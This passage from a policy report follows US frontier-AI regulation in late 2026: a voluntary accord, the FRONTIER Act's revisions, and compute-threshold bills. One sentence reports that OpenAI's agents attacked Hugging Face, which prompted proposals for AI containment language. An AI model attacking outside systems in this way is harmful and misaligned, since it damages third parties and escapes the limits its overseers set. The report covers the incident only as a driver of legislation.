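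The White House preferred voluntary commitments, and on 29 September President Trump signed an accord with the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. As reported, the accord sets no evidence standard, because it doesn't specify how safe a model must be or how sure the auditor must be, and nobody can enforce it in court. Even if an auditor confirmed that a company had the controls it described, the company could still release a model that its own staff thought dangerous.

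### The bills after the midterm elections

All of these texts fell behind schedule. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators might introduce their bill the following week, but five days later Reuters reported that they were still debating it. Trump suggested at the time that he would not sign new rules, because he considered existing powers sufficient.

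The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the committee to take up the bill in September and add language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a floor vote in December.

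Then Democrats won both chambers in November. By 1 December, Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might advance it without Obernolte, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would override only state laws that are less strict, so a state could add, for example, the ban on unreasonable risk that New York dropped. It would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

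Companion bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, also in committee, take a very different approach. They would restrict systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal safety and review process is running. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison. The government would need no evidence to stop a model, because the default is a halt. The bills leave the hardest question, what a developer must prove once the review process exists, to whoever designs that process.
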